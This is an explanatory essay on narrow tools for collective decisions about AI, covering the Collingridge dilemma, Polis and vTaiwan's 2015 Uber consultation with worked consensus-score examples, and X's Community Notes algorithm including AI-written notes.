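# Narrow technologies for collective decisions about transformative AI

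## Why decisions about AI are hard, and what modest tools are meant to do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and voters already face choices about the work that may lead to it. Some researchers and civic technologists propose to help them with modest tools that each do one job within a decision and leave the decision itself to people. Examples include a website that maps opinion and a device that shows whether a data centre is keeping to a limit its owner accepted.

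One such choice is whether and how to slow the training of frontier AI models (the most capable models of the day). Some people inside and outside the industry urged a slowdown in 2026. A government could cap the computing power used in a single training run, require a pause after a serious incident, or leave the pace to the companies. Choosing among these options involves at least five tasks, and a society can do some of them well and others badly.

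| Task | What it involves when the question is slowing AI training | Tools for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the facts | Establishing what current models can do and what harm they have caused | Community Notes, an algorithm that picks out fact-checks which opposed groups of users both find helpful |
| Foreseeing consequences | Estimating how likely a serious accident is with a slowdown and without one | Forecasting platforms and prediction markets |
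| Finding what people want | Learning how people weigh delayed benefits against lower risk | Polis, which groups people by how they vote on short statements; online deliberation platforms; public input into the rules AI models follow |
| Reaching agreement | Finding a policy that groups with different interests can accept | Citizens' assemblies; AI mediators, which are language models that draft statements a group might jointly endorse; negotiation tools |
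| Checking that the agreement is kept | Detecting a company or state that trains a larger model than it promised | Verification devices, ideally ones that do not expose the secrets of the party under inspection |

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sorts AI tools into two groups. Epistemic tools help people understand what is true and what is likely to happen, and coordination tools help groups with competing interests strike agreements and monitor them. Neither group obviously includes tools for finding out what people want. The Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, treats this as a separate field of research, called value elicitation. The separation makes sense because a better forecast won't settle a disagreement about what people want. Two people may accept the same forecast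 about a slowdown and still disagree, because one is waiting for a medicine that faster AI research might deliver and the other expects to lose a job.

Part of the case for such tools comes from research on how groups perform. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes good collective decision-making as protection against both outside shocks and a group's own mistakes. In the experiments it reviews, the way group members interact matters more than how clever each member is, and groups do better when everyone speaks for roughly the same time. If that is right, changing a group's procedure could improve its decisions without changing its members. Most of this research measures the accuracy of estimates, the quality of teamwork or the speed of decisions, so applying it to a national choice about AI is an extrapolation.

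### Narrow tools, well-understood tools and technological fixes

A narrow tool does one bounded task within a decision process and does not make the decision itself. A tool is well understood if someone can explain how it works and people know the main ways it can fail.

The kleroterion, an ancient allotment machine, meets both descriptions. Athens used it to draw citizens at random for its public bodies (Fishkin, 2019, *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*). The machine only selected people, and the Athenians held the draw in public ceremonies. Its chief weakness was also easy to see. It could draw only from citizens who had put themselves on the list, and women, slaves and resident foreigners did not count as citizens with a vote.

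A tool can do a narrow task without being well understood. If a city has a language model condense ten thousand comments on AI policy to two pages, nobody can fully trace why the model kept one comment and dropped another. Many deliberation tools now contain language models. In the text that introduced it, the Collective Intelligence Project already planned to add them to a discussion platform called SpeakEasy, and proposed using machine learning to summarise arguments and pick out comments that connect different perspectives.

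Each tool, and sometimes each part of a tool, has to be tested separately to see whether it is well understood. A platform may count votes with a formula that anyone can check and use a language model to write the summary. An inspector can learn how the count works by reading the formula, but needs measurements to assess the summary, such as how often it leaves out a minority's view or whether the same comments produce a similar text on a second run.

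A technological fix is a technical means of solving or reducing a social or political problem, an approach the physicist Alvin Weinberg defended in the 1960s. Most of the tools in the table fit this definition at least partly, since they are technical and disputes over the pace of AI are political. The term as used here does not imply that a tool works or fails.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes all five tasks harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are visible, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

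Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma apply to frontier training. Before a training run ends, nobody has seen what the finished model can do, so a regulator who wants to stop the run has only forecasts as evidence. By some time after release, companies have built products on the model, workers have rearranged their jobs around it and investors have paid for the data centres, so a restriction that would earlier have inconvenienced one laboratory now has opponents across the economy. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He also thought competition between firms or states made it worse, because rivals put their effort into getting ahead on one path and stop looking for others.

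As Genus and Stirling explain, he mainly advised societies to keep several options open and to favour decisions they can correct, with better prediction only a small part of his answer. He called the cost of applying a remedy after a decision turns out to be mistaken the "control cost". Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less is lost if the choice was wrong. By this reasoning, a cap on training that lapses after a year unless legislators renew it has an advantage over a permanent one. The advantage shrinks if a rival uses the year to build a lead, because letting the cap lapse would not undo that lead.

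Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to share in decisions about it. Genus and Stirling object that he never said how to identify them or how they would gain influence over more powerful parties, a gap that matters for the tools.

The dilemma is a tendency whose severity varies a good deal. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recasts it as a tension between knowledge and control and examines how it played out in practice. In the early 1970s biologists worried that recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from different organisms, might release something catastrophic. They knew very little about the risk, but control was strong because public agencies funded the research and a small, close-knit community carried it out. The research stopped under a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed with tighter laboratory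 rules. No catastrophe followed, though the article acknowledges that this could have been luck. Civil aviation is a more ordinary case, in which standard designs, competent operators and layers of backup make up for incomplete knowledge of how accidents unfold.

The same article lists AI among the hard cases, the "weakly defined technologies". The name covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at "AI" can easily catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Frontier training is a better-defined target. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) point out in *Artificial Canaries* that only a few governments, defence agencies and very large firms can pay for the most ambitious research. They add that large firms can lobby against policies and defence agencies can classify their work, so having few actors to watch does not guarantee control over them.

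Cremer and Whittlestone use a looser definition of "transformative AI" than the one above, covering advances that could affect society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. To gain time, they suggest that experts list the milestones on the way to some major capability or impact, then draw arrows from each milestone to those it would make easier. A milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that lies on the only route to an important advance, serves as an early warning, or "canary". Once researchers reach it, citizens and specialists can debate a specific development before its effects have spread. The method depends on a delay between the warning and what follows, and that delay may be short. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that a good map of milestones might help researchers reach them sooner.

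### Progress, participation and safety

Even with more time, people would still have to choose what to give up. The Collective Intelligence Project describes a "transformative technology trilemma" between progress (advancing what technology can do), participation (letting the public contribute and determine its own course) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). It sees three camps, each willing to sacrifice one of these goals. "Capitalist acceleration" leaves development to markets and sacrifices safety. "Authoritarian technocracy" entrusts dangerous technology to a small group and sacrifices participation. "Shared stagnation" gives the public more say and sacrifices progress.

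China's response to Covid, which relied on strict monitoring and regulation, is the project's example of technocracy. Such a system may make it easier to coordinate against a disease, but people with no say in the policy eventually protested, and the government abruptly reversed it. Similarly, a slowdown of AI training that a small group of officials designed in private could reduce the risk for a time and then collapse for lack of public support.

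The trilemma describes how people argue, and the project does not try to prove that the three goods must conflict. It criticizes each camp for taking the trade-off for granted. The project is more a research programme than a finding. It aims to develop processes that serve all three goods and, where a trade-off is unavoidable, to let people make it with good information about outcomes and preferences.

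### Participation, deliberation and political equality

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, has described a different trilemma, about democratic procedure in general. Fishkin (2020) argues in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* that familiar institutions can combine any two of deliberation, political equality and mass participation, but will usually fail at the third. Deliberation here means discussion in which people hear information and each other's reasons before they judge.

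Elections and referendums count votes equally and involve millions of people, but one vote hardly ever changes the result, so voters have little reason to study a complex issue. Open public meetings can combine participation with serious discussion, but they don't represent everyone equally because the people who attend differ from those who stay at home. When a random sample of people meets to deliberate, everyone has an equal chance of being selected, but very few take part.

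A citizens' assembly takes this last course. Organisers choose its members by lot to resemble a population, and the members deliberate and make recommendations. British Columbia and Ontario have both held one. The group can be small because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. If opinion is evenly split, a simple random sample of 500 people gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, whether the country has five million inhabitants or five hundred million. With 100 people the margin is about 10 points. These figures assume that everyone drawn takes part, but in practice many decline.

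Fishkin's own design, the Deliberative Poll, surveys a random sample before and after it deliberates. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering a switch from pay-as-you-go pensions, in which current workers pay for current pensioners, to individual investment funds. Before deliberation, 69% of the sample supported the switch. After a long weekend of balanced information and small-group discussion, only 29% did, and more people than before favoured raising the consumption tax to support the existing system. Fishkin attributes the change to participants realising that they might have to bear investment losses in their own retirement, a risk they had not considered. He reports that the government eventually followed the same logic, but this does not show that the poll persuaded it.

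The Japanese case also shows the drawback of the third corner of the trilemma. The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why a citizen who still supports the switch, and did not take part in the deliberation, should defer to participants who changed their minds. Fishkin replies that a government has to follow some majority, and that nobody would prefer a jury's vote from before the trial to its vote afterwards. Still, he takes the objection seriously enough to want almost everyone to deliberate. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a paid national holiday for deliberation, and his team has since worked on an automated moderator that could run very large numbers of small online discussions. Until nearly everyone takes part, however, an open process like this draws volunteers, whose conclusions cannot be treated as those of the whole public.

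Bridging is one way to handle a crowd that may be lopsided. It favours statements that win support across groups that usually disagree, rather than those with the most total support. Suppose 1,000 people vote online about AI training, 700 from a group that generally distrusts the AI companies and 300 from a group that generally trusts them. A proposal to ban all large training runs wins 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, or 660 votes. A proposal to require companies to report serious incidents within a week wins 60% of each group, or 600 votes. A simple count ranks the ban first, but a bridging rule ranks incident reporting first, and would still do so if campaigners brought in another thousand people who voted like the larger group. It would also rank the ban lower even if the larger group were right about the danger.

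## Polis and vTaiwan: mapping opinion to find agreement

Polis, an open-source website for mapping opinion, applies bridging by ranking statements by how well they do in every group of voters. Its developers began work in 2012, and public bodies in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands and elsewhere have since used it. Its most famous use was a 2015 Taiwanese consultation about Uber. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, adds evidence about ordinary use, having traced 293 Polis conversations and analysed the votes in 119 of them.

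### How Polis works

A convener, the person or body running the consultation, writes a prompt and usually some "seed" statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.

Participants cannot reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who built the software, explain in *Polis* that without reply threads it is harder for one person to drag a conversation off topic. But this also means nobody has to give a reason or answer one, so Polis alone falls short of deliberation. In Gelauff's data, the median participant spent only about four minutes on the first session, and fewer than one in ten came back for another.

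The votes fill a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as -1 and a pass as 0. Many cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. Polis drops participants with fewer than seven votes and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement. If 70 people agreed with a statement and 30 disagreed, anyone who never saw it gets +0.4.

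Each participant is now a point in a space with one dimension per statement, which is too many to draw. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. These two directions become the axes of a flat map. If people who think Uber is safer than a taxi also tend to think its service is better and oppose a ban, one axis can summarise their answers to all three questions. Polis fills in missing votes with averages, so someone who has voted on only a few statements lands near the middle of the map. It corrects for this by moving such people outwards. For example, it doubles the distance from the centre for a participant who has voted on 25 of 100 statements.

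The software then groups participants using k-means clustering. It places a number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries every number of groups from two to five and chooses the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. None of these steps uses the text of the statements, so the same program works in any language.

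Finally, Polis scores each statement for agreement across the groups. Small and colleagues call the measure "group-aware consensus", and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses the name "group informed consensus". For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of agrees and divides by the number of votes plus 2. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

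score = product over groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme value. A group with no votes on a statement contributes one half, and a single agree raises that only to two thirds. Suppose a conversation has one group of 60 people and one of 40, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agrees in the group of 60 | Agrees in the group of 40 | Total support | Calculation | Score |
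|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 58 | 8 | 66% | 59/62 × 9/42 | 0.20 |
| Statement B | 39 | 26 | 65% | 40/62 × 27/42 | 0.41 |

A simple count puts A ahead by one vote, while Polis gives B twice the score. The smaller group has the same weight as the larger, so near-unanimity among the 60 cannot make up for rejection by the 40. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagree does, because both count as votes but not as agrees. A convener also cannot compare scores between conversations as if they were percentages, because the score depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and about 0.33 with five.

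### Uber in Taiwan, 2015

vTaiwan is an open consultation process that grew out of distrust of the government after the Sunflower Movement, a wave of protest in 2014. That December the minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon of g0v, a community of civic programmers, and asked for volunteers to build a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy, as Participedia recounts. The process they built has four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation.

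According to Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, vTaiwan's original process got its legitimacy from all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing, but Tang and the other organisers found that this did not work for Uber. So vTaiwan used Polis to collect opinions first. The prompt was whether UberX, in which private drivers carry paying passengers, had to obey the same laws as taxi companies.

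Voting ran for about a month from mid-July. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. Reports of the turnout differ. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, a day-by-day study of the voting data, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, whereas Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000 participants. According to Small and colleagues, about 100 people wrote statements, and 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained after moderation and the removal of people who had cast fewer than seven votes.

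The software found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second, and two from the third day on. The final split was 45% and 54%, according to slides on Speaker Deck. The smaller group wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, and the larger one generally preferred Uber to taxis. Small and colleagues describe the two groups as anti-Uber and pro-Uber.

Several statements nevertheless won support in both groups. Participants agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance, that regulation should be fair and that passenger safety mattered most. One of the most popular statements asked the government to use Uber's arrival to improve taxi supervision, so that taxi drivers and passengers could enjoy the same quality of service. A translated account reposted in nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* reports 95% agreement with this statement.

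On 27 August the organisers brought the parties together in a live-streamed meeting (transcript in archive.tw, 2015). Officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries attended, along with taxi companies, academics and Uber. Tang presented six joint recommendations from the Polis vote and acknowledged that some of them contradicted each other. The transport ministry replied that Uber was a taxi business because it set the prices, dispatched the cars and handled the payments. The ministry added that Taiwanese cities already had too many taxis and that their drivers earned little. Each side could find support for its position in the Polis map. Uber's representatives, for example, pointed to statements on which both groups agreed, including one that new developments called for new regulation.

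The dispute went on for years. Uber later worked through rental-car companies, and in 2019 the ministry proposed rules against this arrangement. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry's 60-day consultation had excluded drivers, rental companies and customers. Taipei Times (2019) reported that an Uber executive called for someone to lead a consultation and "get everybody at the table". According to Tang, Uber eventually became a registered taxi fleet that may not charge less than the metered fare. The law also changed for everyone else. Taxis no longer have to be yellow and can charge more when demand is high, and rural cooperatives can dispatch cars through an app.

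It is hard to say how much of this came from Polis. Moats and Tseng report that the consensus entered the legislative process and led the ministry to revise several clauses of its rules. Tang credits passengers and drivers, including Uber's, with setting the norms, but was an organiser of the process and later a minister, and so is not a neutral witness. The ministry itself argued at the 2015 meeting for treating Uber as a taxi company. The vote may have contributed to the looser rules for ordinary taxis, which fit the popular statement about raising their quality, but nobody can tell whether the ministry would have loosened them anyway.

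### vTaiwan's record and its work on AI

On its website, last updated in December 2023, vTaiwan claims that 80% of its more than 28 cases led to "decisive government action", which would be about 22 cases. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists a law that parliament passed on closely held companies, a settlement between activists over online alcohol sales, and several rules on ride-sharing. *Where do we go as a society?*, by vTaiwan's organisers, adds a law that lets financial technology firms run supervised experiments.

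The 80% figure is vTaiwan's own count, and the website does not define "decisive action", which might mean a statute or something much smaller. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, points out that the government could also refuse to discuss a topic on vTaiwan. The cases therefore came from questions officials were already willing to discuss, and the success rate would probably be lower for questions they preferred to avoid.

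This weakness contributed to vTaiwan's decline. Ministries did not have to use the process or follow its results, and its several stages demanded a lot from participants, which favoured educated people who were comfortable with technology. The Bertelsmann Stiftung found that vTaiwan had come to be used mainly for digital policy. By 2021 Polis had also become part of Join, a larger successor platform. According to Small and colleagues, half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed to Join.

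vTaiwan turned to AI in 2023, when it worked with the research institute Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute on a project in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The organisers identified issues, gathered expert knowledge, opened a Polis conversation and used AI to analyse the results. In face-to-face meetings afterwards, they put points of strong agreement into the main documents and set contentious ones aside for further work. The project was meant to bring a Taiwanese perspective to the principles behind systems such as ChatGPT. vTaiwan's account of it names no rule that OpenAI changed as a result. For 2024 the organisers planned to take up the government's guidelines on generative AI and its draft AI Basic Law, separately from the citizens' assembly that Taiwan held that year.

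### Who takes part and who writes the statements

A Polis conversation usually draws volunteers, who may not be representative of the public. In the instructions for vTaiwan's Uber vote, *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers told participants that the system was not a headcount and aimed to find different groups and the opinions they shared. This is a reasonable answer if some groups are over- or under-represented, but it does not help people who do not take part, because they cannot form a group.

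In 2018 Aufstehen, a new left-wing movement in Germany, held the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, asking its early supporters what it should stand for. More than 33,000 took part, but even agreement across the groups in that conversation was only among people drawn to Aufstehen. A convener can avoid this problem by inviting a representative sample, as Anthropic did with about a thousand US adults when it used Polis to draft rules for a language model.

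Giving small groups equal weight also leaves the score open to manipulation. Polis favours easy access over strict identification, and Gelauff notes that a person who clears their cookies may count as several participants. If a campaigner posed as 40 participants who all disagreed with a statement, and the software treated them as a group, their factor in the score would be 1/42, or about 0.02. That would be enough to give the statement a low score even if everyone else supported it.

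The convener also has considerable influence. In the 119 conversations, the median convener wrote 23 statements before voting opened. Participants wrote many more, but moderators rejected nearly half of those, and only about 16% of participants wrote any. In the Uber case, Moats and Tseng found that the moderator often deleted long statements or replaced them with shorter versions. The statement that received the most negative votes, which the moderator had probably reworded, was that the government should simply suspend Uber and that citizens had no need to give their opinions. The prompt also invited a yes or no answer, which may have encouraged a split into two camps.

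Moderators could use this power to suppress dissent, but Gelauff's figures do not suggest that this is common. Rejected statements drew more passes and fewer agrees than other statements in the same conversation, but not significantly more disagrees, which fits statements that people found unclear or irrelevant. These figures are averages, however, and would not reveal one convener who removed an awkward proposal before anyone could vote on it.

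### Agreement on vague wording

Gelauff found that 82% of Polis statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. Some of this agreement is only about general principles. In the Uber vote, both groups put safety first and wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer and whether Uber was already regulated enough.

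One of the six joint recommendations, that regulation should not protect vested interests, settled little because each side could use it against the other. At the August meeting, Tang had to explain that "vested interests" did not necessarily mean taxis and could include UberX. The transport ministry then denied that its rules protected any vested interests.

*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that the most widely approved points may be among the less relevant ones, so a search for common ground should also consider how much an issue matters to the discussion. Small and colleagues have considered a button for marking a statement as important, and Moats and Tseng support the idea. But a statement marked as important can still be vague. In a conversation about AI training, every group could favour safety and call it important, and a legislator would not learn from this whether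 to cap computing power.

Liability insurance is a better result because it specifies an obligation and who must meet it. Polis can find such agreements only if someone writes a specific statement and the moderator lets it through.

### Missing votes and unstable groups

The worked example assumed that everyone voted. In practice, participation varied with the type of conversation. Gelauff estimates that the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations with a small, nearly fixed set, and on 15% in open-ended conversations that keep admitting new statements.

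Missing votes would do little harm if they were random, but they can inflate a statement's score if they come mostly from people who dislike it. If 28 of the 40 people in the smaller group dislike statement A but leave before seeing it, only 12 vote on it, including all 8 who agree. The group's factor then rises from 9/42 to 9/14, and A's score rises from 0.20 to 0.61, well above statement B's.

Several features of Polis make the gaps uneven. People who come early never see later statements unless they return. Since 2018 the software has also been designed to choose the next statement using a formula that favours statements that are new, that separate the groups or that people agree with. With ten votes each and everything else equal, a statement everybody agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up as one everybody disagreed with. A few early passes can also keep a statement out of view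 for a long time.

Between March 2025 and July 2026 a programming error switched this formula off, and Polis showed statements with roughly equal probability. Conversations from those 16 months therefore worked differently from earlier ones, and conveners had no obvious way of noticing. Gelauff could find the error because the code is public. The Uber vote took place before the formula existed, so it did not have this bias, though early voters still missed the later statements.

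Filling the gaps with averages does not solve the problem. Small and colleagues call their correction for missing votes somewhat ad hoc and acknowledge that the choice of statements violates the correction's assumptions. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data like the votes on Polis. In the Uber vote, the two axes captured 28% of the variation, so the groups came from a map that left out most of it.

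The views of those groups overlapped. Moats and Tseng found that many "anti-Uber" participants liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, while many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. They suspect that showing people two separate camps may have deepened the division. Statements praising or attacking Uber became common shortly after the software settled on two groups, but this timing is weak evidence that one caused the other.

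Polis cannot report that a conversation has only one group, because its search starts at two. The number of groups it reports also depends partly on earlier rounds of clustering, since each round starts from the previous result. When Gelauff clustered the final votes from scratch, he found the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33, and fewer in 9. He does not claim that his numbers are better. But the consensus score is a product over groups, so a different division can change which statements rank highest.

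Polis only partly meets the standard of a well-understood tool. Anyone can read its formula and code, but the data it exports are not enough to reproduce the groups it reported. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes. If they publish it, outsiders can check whether an agreement holds when participants are grouped differently.

### Summaries by language models

Officials rarely want a table of votes, so someone has to turn the results into prose. Members of the Polis team explored using language models to do this in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) and found that limits on how much text a model could take in markedly affected the quality of its output. This matters less now because newer models accept far more text, but a summary can still fail even when the model has read everything.

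Micah Weinberg's *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the main errors in automated summaries. These summaries tend to understate disagreement and omit uncommon views. Some sound plausible but misstate what participants wrote. When contributions come in several languages, the summary often adopts the majority's framing. Weinberg illustrates these errors with invented cases, such as 200 comments about an immigrant neighbourhood that are lost among 10,000 on a transit plan. The article does not measure how often the errors occur.

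Polis results are easy to summarise badly. In the Uber data, the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi service could improve. The votes distinguish these two claims, but a model that sorts statements by topic might merge them into a general complaint about taxis and report that everyone shared it. Adding a language model also gives up one advantage of the original design, whose analysis did not depend on the language of the statements.

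A convener can avoid much of this by presenting a short list of participants' own statements, with each group's votes beside them. The choice of statements then matters. In a randomised trial that Gelauff cites, Venkat (2024) showed people summaries from Polis and from other algorithms. Participants felt better represented by a method from computational social choice, the study of voting rules, than by the Polis summary.

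When a model writes the summary, Micah Weinberg wants independent tests to show that it preserves dissenting and rare views about as well as human summarisers do, and would bar any tool that fails. Polis data suit such a test because the software already calculates which statements each group supports much more than everyone else does. A checker can take the smallest group's list and count how many of those statements are recognisable in the summary.

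## Community Notes: an algorithm for facts that opposed groups accept

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, applies bridging to factual claims. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The programme began as Birdwatch in January 2021, when X was still called Twitter. Because notes make factual claims, unlike the opinions that Polis maps, researchers can check whether the notes that both sides accept are also correct.

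### How the algorithm chooses notes

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Most cells in the resulting table are empty, as in Polis, but Community Notes fits a model to the ratings it has instead of filling the gaps with averages. The technique, matrix factorisation, is also common in services that recommend films. *Understanding Birdwatch*, an explainer on the algorithm, gives the formula for the rating that a user u is likely to give a note n:

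predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The global mean, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater term, i_u, is higher for lenient raters. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product raises the prediction when both lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The note term, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

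The software adjusts all the numbers until its predictions come as close as possible to the actual ratings, which gives people with similar rating histories similar factors. It receives no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, but in practice negative factors correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

Suppose the global mean is 0.4, every rater has average leniency (so the rater terms are zero), and left-wing raters have a factor of -1 and right-wing raters +1. All the left-wing raters like note A, and all the right-wing raters reject it. Everyone likes note B.

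| | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Note's viewpoint factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | -0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for left-wing raters and 0.4 + 0.1 - 0.5 = 0 for right-wing raters. The note's viewpoint accounts for most of its support, so its note term is low. If 90 left-wing and 10 right-wing people rated note A, 90% would approve of it, but the same values in the formula would still fit every rating, and the note term would stay at 0.1. X's public guide to the algorithm gives 0.40 as the basic threshold for display, so X would show note B and not note A.

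A few favourable ratings are not enough, because the model applies a fixed penalty that pulls each note term towards zero. The penalty has less effect as ratings accumulate. If it weighed as much as five ratings, note B's term would be 0.30 after five ratings and 0.48 after twenty. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme. X also has a separate filter for notes whose early ratings divide sharply along political lines, and a note can fail it even if most of its ratings are favourable.

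The algorithm does not check notes against the evidence, so a false note that appealed to both sides would score as well as a true one. The case for Community Notes therefore depends on whether people who disagree about politics tend to agree on accurate notes.

### Accuracy, sharing and belief

In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the Community Notes they examined about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Volunteers writing about medicine can link to authoritative sources, but such sources may not exist for a disputed claim about the dangers of an unreleased AI model.

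Most studies of sharing find that displaying a note slows a post's spread. Slaughter and colleagues used posts without notes to estimate how noted posts would otherwise have spread, and found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced spread by an average of 62% and raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103%. But Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* that a later analysis by Chuai's group found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

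The findings may be compatible, since a note can sharply slow the spread of one post without reducing misinformation much overall. Most misleading posts may never get a note, and the rest may get one late. If a post collects 80% of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the remaining reposts by 46% lowers the total by only about 9%.

Fewer experiments have tested how notes affect belief. Borenstein and colleagues describe one by Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), in which people were better at identifying misleading posts when notes appeared beside them. Participants of all political leanings also trusted the notes more than bare labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers". In another experiment by Kankham and Hou, notes reduced belief in positive rumours more than links to related news articles did, but the articles worked better against negative rumours.

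Notes have less influence on the people who write misleading posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received a displayed note between October 2022 and June 2024 with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that were never displayed. The corrected users did not detectably reduce their misleading posts afterwards. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that corrected users also kept their followers. A review, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), cites evidence that a note can even draw attention to an account and bring it more followers, as well as a study in which notes led to angrier replies.

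### Most notes never appear

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, covers the 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed fewer than one in ten of them. Most of the rest stayed in the category "Needs More Ratings" and were never rejected. Many had too few raters for a decision, and the polarisation filter had stopped others.

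Notes that did get a decision waited a median of about six hours. Roughly three quarters had one within 15 hours, but a tenth took nearly two days. These waits are measured from when the note was written, and the post may already have been circulating for hours by then.

The shortage of raters is easier to fix than disagreement among them. R Street counted 7,040 notes by AI writers that were held up only by a lack of ratings, and projected that about 6,200 of them would be displayed with enough ratings. This assumes that these notes are as good as the ones by the same writers that were rated. The true number could be lower, because raters may have skipped them for a reason, such as that the post hardly needed correcting.

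### Notes written by AI

X has responded to the shortage of notes mainly by letting AI systems write them. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X accepted the first AI writer in September 2025. By the following September, the combined number of human and AI notes displayed each day had risen by 86%.

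Outside developers can run AI writers, but each new writer must first submit practice notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and opinion. Once a writer is admitted, its daily quota depends on its score, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all the notes that count towards its record. A writer with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100 scores 10% and may publish 50 notes a day, while one that scores 20% may publish 500.

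The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X's parent company, SpaceXAI. It predicts which of the posts flagged by users are likely to end up with a displayed note. Two versions of the company's Grok model research these posts and draft notes, unless they conclude that none is needed. Other models then screen the drafts. After a note is published, another model checks its ratings every minute and can withdraw it after as few as three ratings if it seems likely to fail. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while its notes received 22% of all ratings.

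Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on the comparison. R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. AI writers choose which posts to write about, which may raise their display rate in R Street's figures. In Li and Bakker's trial, the AI writer was at a disadvantage because X made a post available to it only after enough users had flagged the post. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human ones were written earlier in two thirds of cases and so had longer to collect ratings.

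To get around the difference in timing, Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored higher, but the difference in how many AI and human notes would have been displayed was not statistically significant.

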